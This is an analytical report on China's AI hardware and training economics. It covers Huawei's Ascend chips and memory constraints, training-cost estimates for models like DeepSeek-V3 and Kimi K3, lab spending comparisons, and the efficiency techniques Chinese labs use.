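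### Horinger: what weaker chips cost in power

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the first AI building there was running by June 2025 and that three buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. That is 7% of the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2, although Horinger has 18% as much electrical power.

Horinger's 170 megawatts works out to 2.1 kilowatts for each of its 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2. Its estimated cost per H100-equivalent is higher, at $79,000 against $32,200, only because of this difference in power.

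China has a reputation for cheap, plentiful electricity, but this can make up for only a limited difference in equipment costs. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity at Colossus 2 costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running one H100-equivalent there for a year then costs about $745. Electricity at Horinger would have to cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to match that. Even free electricity would save Horinger only $745 a year per H100-equivalent relative to Colossus 2, where the servers and networking cost about $3,700 a year per H100-equivalent when the expense is spread over six years. Free electricity would therefore make up for equipment that cost a fifth more per unit of computing power, but not for equipment that cost twice as much.

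A gigawatt figure for a Chinese site means little until we know which chips the site will use and whether its owner can get enough of them. If all of Alibaba's planned 20 gigawatts went to computing equipment, it would support about 9.5 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and over 23 million at Colossus 2's.

Horinger's next big building will use even more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Ascend 950 has faster memory than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, but is slower at arithmetic.

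### Memory, manufacturing and software

Huawei's new chip, the 950, does less arithmetic than the older 910C because Huawei cut the size of each processor from about 665 square millimetres to 400. A smaller piece of silicon is less likely to contain a defect, and defects are a bigger problem for the 950. Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less reliable. As of July 2025, fewer than half of the comparable chips SMIC made were usable, against 90% at TSMC, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

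Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The tightest limit in 2026 is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

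| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six will use Chinese HBM.

Huawei's software is also a problem. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to get the most out of its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. Software may be the easiest of the three problems to fix, since Chinese labs that have to use Huawei's chips will find the faults and have a strong incentive to help correct them.

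Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1–2% of total US output. Still, 880,000 is more than the combined computing power of the Ascend chips that ChinaTalk counted from previous years, so Huawei is growing quickly.

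Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 to one. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the gap in HBM to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips will have widened the gap in computing per gigabyte to nine times, so the combined gap will still be about 100 to one. Huawei would then be making about a million H100-equivalents a year.

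The 1% figure excludes smuggled HBM and chips that use other kinds of memory, which together account for most of Huawei's production this year, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But Epoch AI finds that Huawei is unlikely to come close to Nvidia even under generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11%. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for inference than arithmetic, and by that measure Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2% without smuggling.

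### Do four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures come from a leaked transcript of a private meeting. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused its next round of fundraising and that Liang was annoyed about the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least broadly genuine.

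Cunningham (2026) tested that four-to-one ratio in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* by modelling how the chips would perform, and found that the result depends on the task the chips are running.

The four-to-one ratio is fairly accurate for inference, though it slightly understates the performance of Huawei's chips. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 produces as much text as 2.9 to 3.3 Huawei 950DTs. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic in inference, because a chip has to read many of the model's weights from memory to produce each piece of text, and the GB300 has only about twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. The two chips also use about the same energy per piece of text, which one would not expect from Horinger's figures for kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

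Training depends more on arithmetic, where the GB300 is about five times as fast. It also requires every chip in the cluster to keep exchanging updates with the others, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands more. Allowing for this lost time, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 can do as much training as eight to ten 950DTs or 910Cs.

DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are worth about 5,000 GB300s for inference, if they are Huawei 950DTs, but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training. These figures are estimates from a model, and Huawei's chips have had little independent testing.

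Cunningham calculates that the fleet could probably handle 11–17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day if it mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model. Demand from paying customers is perhaps 3–10 trillion. That would leave room for much of DeepSeek's post-training, since most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which is inference. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but nobody has shown that it used them for pre-training.

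### LongCat 2.0

Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, including pre-training, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It hasn't named the manufacturer or said how long the run took, but it has released enough detail for Cunningham to check whether the claim is plausible.

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only a small part of it works on any one piece of text. On average that part has 48 billion parameters. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, and by the usual rule of thumb training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

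6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and suggests Meituan used the older Ascend 910B or a similar chip. A 910B can theoretically perform about 376 trillion operations a second. Huawei has reported reaching 30% of theoretical speed in a large training run of its own. At that rate, a 910B would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a day, and training LongCat would take about a million chip-days. If failures and restarts waste 40% of the time, it would take 1.7 million chip-days, or just over a month on 50,000 chips.

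So the claim is plausible. Meituan also says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, which would be impressive on a cluster this size, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The model is decent but well short of the frontier, scoring about as well on independent benchmarks as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

The cluster was also small by American standards. Its 50,000 910Bs were equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, or 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Under November's rental rule, a Chinese company can rent at most 750 H100s from one data centre without a licence. The same training run would take well over a year on that many chips, even at 30% of full speed with no interruptions.

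Chinese chips may be able to train a better model than LongCat. Kimi K3 probably took a little over twice as much computation to train as LongCat, if Moonshot used a similar amount of text. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support the whole development of a model like K3, including the experiments. That is 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion, fewer than Horinger holds today. But DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

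## What a frontier model costs, and what the low published figures leave out

Anyone can estimate the cost of a training run if the lab has published the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. The method has three steps:

1. Operations: FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
2. Chip-hours: FLOP ÷ (the chip's top speed per second × utilisation × 3,600)
3. Cost: chip-hours × the hourly price of a chip

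The six in the first step is the approximate number of operations a chip performs per active parameter for each training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to predict the next token, and about four to work out how the weights should change. Inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model aren't used for that token, so they don't count. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. It is usually well under half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

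The rule leaves out some computation, including comparing each token with earlier ones. Cunningham, who used it for LongCat, treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, but it is still the best model to practise on because DeepSeek published nearly all the numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

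6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needs about 2.64 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $5.3 million.

DeepSeek's own figures, at the same price, are:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
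|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The pre-training estimate is within about 1% of the reported figure, but only because we picked a convenient utilisation. To estimate the cost of other Chinese models, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that H800s reach 15–35% utilisation in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Using only those ranges, we would have estimated the cost of V3's pre-training at between $4 million and $18 million. That spread roughly indicates the method's accuracy when a lab doesn't disclose its chip-hours.

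DeepSeek's reported hours are at the efficient end of the range but believable. The company did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and its utilisation was only about 23% of the H800's 8-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used somewhat different formulas and arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing.

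Other labs' disclosures make V3 look less exceptional. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the chip-hours for several models, including gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI trained it in 2.1 million H100-hours, a quarter fewer than DeepSeek used for V3 on chips with the same arithmetic speed. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million. The two models aren't equals, since gpt-oss has only about 5 billion active parameters and was never OpenAI's best model, but an American lab can also produce a useful model with a final run that costs a few million dollars.

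There is little reason to doubt that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. The dispute is about how much of DeepSeek's spending that figure covers.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI has published less. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and uses 16 of its 896 "experts" at a time, which works out at about 104 billion active parameters. But the company has not disclosed how many training tokens, chips or chip-hours it used, or what type of chips, as 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes.

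Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The token count is a guess, taken from LongCat, which a different company trained. The estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 20 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10²⁵ with 60 trillion. Cunningham's own total, 2.4 × 10²⁵, is a tenth more than the formula gives, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the token count.

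At 25% utilisation, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 24.5 million H100-class chip-hours, which cost $49 million at $2 an hour. The figure is $26 million under Denain and Wu's most favourable assumptions and $123 million under their least favourable.

The token count is plausible given Moonshot's reported hardware, but we can't confirm it that way. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot leases about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. (Alibaba denied that they were H200s, but not that it had supplied 20,000 chips.) If they are H100-class chips, the run would have taken about 51 days, which is practical, but a run twice as long would be practical too.

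The cost estimate should be based on active parameters. People often use total parameters instead, which for K3 would multiply the estimate by 27, to about $1.3 billion. The total matters for memory, because the chips have to store all 2.8 trillion parameters.

The $49 million also excludes post-training, which is no longer a negligible cost. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored far higher on Anthropic's index of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of that improvement must have come after pre-training. Moonshot has not said how much reinforcement learning K3 needed. Chips usually run at lower utilisation during reinforcement learning, so each operation costs more.

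### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said in its report that its $5.576 million figure for V3 excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model and train it again to see what difference that part made. A lab may do this hundreds of times, usually with small models, before a big training run.

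We can get some idea of the size of this missing cost from other companies. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate how much of that money went on the final runs of released models, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

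| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%.

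If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its $5.6 million final run would imply $25–58 million of R&D computing. Cunningham suggests that K3's final run was perhaps a fifth or less of the programme's total computing, which would put the total at about $245 million or more.

A lab that is catching up should be able to devote a larger share of its spending to final training runs, because the leaders have already found out which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu consider the figures inconclusive because they cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

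DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of one of its own R1-series models. The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training almost certainly don't include the compute used to create the R1 model.

R1's published cost covers even less, only what it took to turn an existing model, V3, into R1. In September 2025 DeepSeek put it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That would cost only about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the $294,000 must include other stages. DeepSeek had also used older Nvidia A100 chips for early experiments with smaller models.

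MiniMax's M1 is a similar case. Its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $530,000, but that figure leaves out an earlier stage in which MiniMax trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

Staff add to the cost. Z.ai spent $72 million on employees in the first half of 2025 alone, about 13 times the published cost of V3. Failed runs and data also cost money, but no Chinese lab has given a separate figure for either. US agencies say that some Chinese labs also saved money by training on the outputs of American models. If so, the developers of those models paid part of the development cost.

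The chips are a more complicated omission. V3 trained on 2,048 H800s. A data centre with that many chips would cost about $66 million at the $32,200 per H100-equivalent that we estimated for Colossus 2. But it would be wrong to add all of that to V3's bill, because the run took only 57 days and the chips could then do other work. The $2 hourly price also already covers some of the cost of buying them. A chip rented out all year at that price earns $17,520, which would repay $32,200 in less than two years, ignoring electricity and other running costs.

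The hourly price leaves out the cost of having the chips available for the rest of the year. A lab can't rent 2,048 connected chips for exactly 57 days and pay nothing while its researchers decide what to try next. Renting at short notice can also be expensive. Anthropic blamed a fall in its margins in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, according to the research firm Sacra.

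Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The lower end is about what we would expect from adding the cost of experiments to that of the final run. Estimates in the hundreds of millions probably count DeepSeek's stock of chips or several years of its research. None of these estimates shows that the $5.6 million figure was false.

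### One run against a year of capex

The $294,000 training cost of DeepSeek's R1 covers improving a model that DeepSeek already had, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of building a new one. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* set the figure against big technology companies' spending on AI and treated it as a refutation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted in mid-2024 that training costs would rise until a new model could cost more than $100 billion.

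The same error is common with V3. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, roughly 45,000 times the cost of V3's final run. That ratio compares the purchase price of equipment that four companies will use for years with less than two months' rent for training one model. It is a poor measure of efficiency even between Chinese companies. Alibaba's capex in a single quarter of 2026 was over 1,000 times the cost of V3's final run, but that doesn't make DeepSeek 1,000 times as efficient as Alibaba.

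### Comparing whole companies

It makes more sense to compare labs' total spending. Epoch AI has broken down the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai for parts of 2025. For Anthropic, it had to rely on press reports, which suggested total expenses of $9.7 billion for the year. Anthropic has since reported $12.65 billion in its prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
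|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $12.65 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| All computing | $7.33 billion | $180 million | $192 million |
| Computing for R&D | About $4.1 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) | $142 million | $183 million |
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

The spending figures cover different periods, so we compare them at annual rates. Over a full year at the same rate, MiniMax would have spent about $420 million and Z.ai about $620 million. On that basis, Anthropic spent 30 times as much as MiniMax and 20 times as much as Z.ai. The ratios for computing are almost the same, because computing made up 57–62% of costs at all three companies. For R&D computing alone, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai.

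These ratios are approximate. Z.ai's spending was growing quickly, so doubling its first-half figure probably understates its full-year spending. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on R&D computing at $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for twelve. One of the periods is probably wrong. If twelve months is correct, Anthropic spent 29 times as much as MiniMax on R&D computing, instead of 22 times.

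DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish accounts, and neither do the AI teams inside Alibaba and ByteDance, which may well spend much more than MiniMax. The difference has probably also changed since 2025. Anthropic's computing costs more than quadrupled between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, so a Chinese lab would have had to more than quadruple its spending to keep the ratio the same.

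### What American training runs cost

American labs rarely publish the cost of their best models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, CTV News reported.

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the model, so it skipped the first step of the method and estimated chip-hours directly. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give 187 million chip-hours and a cost of about $375 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

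That is nearly 70 times the cost of V3's final run, but GPT-4o is a better comparison for V3 than GPT-4.5 is. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as many as V3.

American training runs have not grown steadily since then. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million with the same chips, utilisation and price we used for K3. Anthropic uses a mixture of chips, including Google's and Amazon's, so its real cost per operation will be different.

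K3's estimated $49 million is a little over a fifth of that. If the guess about K3's tokens is right, the final run for most of Anthropic's 2026 models was less than five times as large as K3's. Anthropic's largest models may be well above 10²⁶ FLOP, since Kaplan was describing only "most" of its models. K3 was also not as good as the best American models when it came out, and Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

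The remaining cost gap is about 20 or 30 to one between Anthropic and the two Chinese labs with published accounts, but probably less than five to one between K3's final training run and those of most new Claude models. The gap between company budgets can be much larger than the gap between training runs because budgets also cover experiments, staff and serving customers. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion running its models in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while Z.ai spent $9 million in half a year.

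## How Chinese labs get more from each chip

Most leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts, and their developers also use other methods to reduce arithmetic, memory use or waiting time. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods in enough detail for us to estimate the savings and trade-offs of most of them.

### Mixture of experts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the feed-forward network. For each token, a router scores every expert and selects the few with the highest scores. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones.

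In nearly every layer, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight of them, plus one more that works on every token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion on average | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

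LongCat activates between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meituan varied the number in an earlier model by adding experts that do no computation, so that the model uses less computation on easy tokens.

Cunningham calculates that LongCat would have taken 33 times as much computation to train if it had used all its parameters on every token. That overstates the practical saving, because a much smaller model that used all its parameters could probably match LongCat. A fairer comparison holds computation fixed and changes only the number of experts. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2, its 2025 model, and found that adding experts consistently reduced prediction error, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

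Models can't keep getting sparser for ever. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the notes published with the model, argues that mixture-of-experts models are already sparser than is optimal. Meituan instead put 135 billion of LongCat's parameters into a lookup table of short token sequences, which takes very little arithmetic to use.

The main drawback is the memory that the idle experts take up. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights need about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill more than 17 H800s, not counting the memory needed to handle users' requests. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more closely linked chips. Needing so much memory is awkward for Chinese labs because high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip.

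Routing can also overload some chips while others sit idle, if the router keeps choosing the same experts. During V3's training, DeepSeek's software checked the load after every step, then made the busy experts slightly less likely to be chosen and the idle ones slightly more likely.

### Compressing the record of earlier text

Attention needs memory too. Each layer has many attention "heads", which work in parallel. For every token, each head calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The head compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the more closely a key matches, the more of that token's value the head uses. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the chips store them in a "key-value cache" instead of calculating them again.

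DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. With ordinary attention, each layer would have to store this much for each token:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads, and another 64 numbers that deal with the token's position:

512 + 64 = 576 numbers

DeepSeek's version of attention stores 57 times less data per token than ordinary attention. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need about 4 megabytes per token, while V3 needs 70 kilobytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that comes to 512 gigabytes with ordinary attention and 9 gigabytes with DeepSeek's version. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the text would fill more than six chips with ordinary attention and about a ninth of one chip with DeepSeek's version.

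The 57-fold figure overstates DeepSeek's advantage over other labs, because many had already moved on from ordinary attention. In 2023 Google researchers published grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. A common setup has eight groups and stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, so DeepSeek's saving over that is only 3.6-fold. DeepSeek's method also needs some extra arithmetic to compress and rebuild the numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the method's quality as comparable to that of ordinary attention.

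Moonshot went further with K3 and replaced the cache with a fixed-size memory in most attention layers. Each head in those layers keeps a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head stores 256 numbers per token, so the grid is smaller than an ordinary head's cache for any text longer than 64 tokens. But a fixed-size memory can't keep every detail of a long document, which is presumably why K3 still has some layers with a conventional cache.

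### Sparse attention

Compression reduces what the chips have to store, but each new token still has to be compared with every earlier one. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons and the millionth needs about a million. For a text of L tokens, the total for each head is:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + L ≈ L² ÷ 2

In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. In sparse attention, the model compares each token with only a fixed number of earlier ones. DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses at most 2,048 (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), so doubling the text only doubles the work.

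| Length of text | Comparisons, full attention | Comparisons, 2,048 chosen tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8 million | 6 million | 1.3-fold |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.2 billion | 260 million | 32-fold |
| 1 million tokens | 500 billion | 2 billion | 244-fold |

Sparse attention saves almost no computation on a short question, but it saves a great deal for an AI agent keeping track of a large software project.

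The real savings are smaller than the table suggests, because choosing the 2,048 tokens also takes computation. DeepSeek uses a small component called an indexer, which gives every earlier token a rough score. The indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length, though each comparison takes about a tenth as much computation as in full attention, according to *IndexCache* (2026). If that figure is exact, the saving at 128,000 tokens falls from 32-fold to less than eightfold, and it stays below tenfold however long the text is. To reduce the indexer's work, Meituan's LongCat and DeepSeek's newest models let several layers share one indexer's choices.

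DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1, instead of training it from scratch. It first froze all of V3.1's weights and trained only the new indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then switched on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as V3's pre-training used. V3.2 performed about as well as V3.1 on standard benchmarks and scored four points higher in an outside test on long documents.

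DeepSeek's next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), combines selection with compression in two types of attention layer. The first merges small groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and selects the most relevant ones. The second compresses much more heavily and reads all the resulting entries. In the smaller V4-Flash model, the first type selects 512 entries and the second compresses every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At that ratio, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. Both types keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since the next word often depends on them.

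For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates how much each V4 model needs relative to V3.2:

| Model | Computation per new token | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

These savings are large, but DeepSeek chose to compare the models at a million tokens, a length that favours V4-Pro. Nobody was running V3.2 on texts that long, because it could handle only 128,000 tokens. On short texts, V4-Pro could need more computation than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters compared with V3.2's 37 billion.

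### Keeping the chips busy

The other methods have less to do with the model's design than with how fast the chips get through the work.

DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so software has to scale the numbers to fit. If one number in a large block is far bigger than the rest, scaling the block to fit it pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled its numbers in smaller groups, so that an unusually large number would affect only its own group. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too crudely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it regularly moved the running totals to more precise circuits. Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision. Because of these measures, the actual speedup was less than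 double. In trials on two smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training achieved.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time instead of one, which provides more feedback from the same training text. This method, called multi-token prediction, can also speed up inference. A small module guesses the second token, and the main model checks the guess on its next pass. If four in five guesses are right, the model produces 1.8 tokens per pass on average. Training and running the module takes extra computation. For V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, DeepSeek left multi-token prediction out of pre-training and trained a separate guessing module afterwards. This suggests that the method was mainly useful for speeding up answers.

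A mixture of experts also requires a lot of communication between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to reach the right ones. DeepSeek's engineers found that V3's chips would spend about as long on communication as on computation. They therefore fed batches of text through the chain of chips from both ends, so that the chips could work on one batch while another's data was in transit. When communication and computation take equally long, overlapping them perfectly halves the total time. To do this, DeepSeek had to store two copies of the parameters and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

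For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller groups, so computation could start as soon as the first group's data arrived. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good version that didn't overlap data transfer with computation, and some reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Moonshot's best-known contribution is to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. The newer Muon works on a whole grid of weights at once and evens out the changes so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. This takes extra arithmetic at each step, but the model learns faster. Muon can make attention scores grow out of control in large models, so Moonshot developed a version for Kimi K2 that limits them. For K3 it applied Muon to each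 attention head separately. DeepSeek switched to Muon for most of V4's parameters, partly following Moonshot's method.

Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure measures improvement for a given amount of compute and reflects the new attention mechanism, the sparser experts, and better data and training recipes together. The figure compares K3 with Moonshot's own earlier model, so it doesn't show whether K3 is more efficient than an American one.

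### Post-training

DeepSeek used 0.2% as many chip-hours for V3's post-training as for its pre-training. A year later, the figure for V3.2 was over 10%. Much of the recent improvement in Chinese models has come from post-training.

The work is largely inventing tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. One of V3.2's tasks was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel, restaurant or attraction, and with spending limits that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a good plan is difficult, but a short program can check whether a plan breaks the rules. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 tasks, including 50,000 for searching the web and 25,000 for fixing software.

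The model then attempts each task several times. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the training software gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. It then uses these values to adjust the weights. The lab doesn't have to train a second large model to judge each attempt, which some older methods require.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the clearest example of what post-training can do. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, released in June, and trained it on a larger and more varied set of tasks, using more compute. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, but it beat the much larger Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some.

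DeepSeek had a similar result. At the end of July it released a new V4-Flash with the same design and size as April's preview. DeepSeek reports that, after more post-training, the small model beat the preview of V4-Pro on several programming and agent benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that the September model's post-training used no new algorithms, only changes to the data and tasks.

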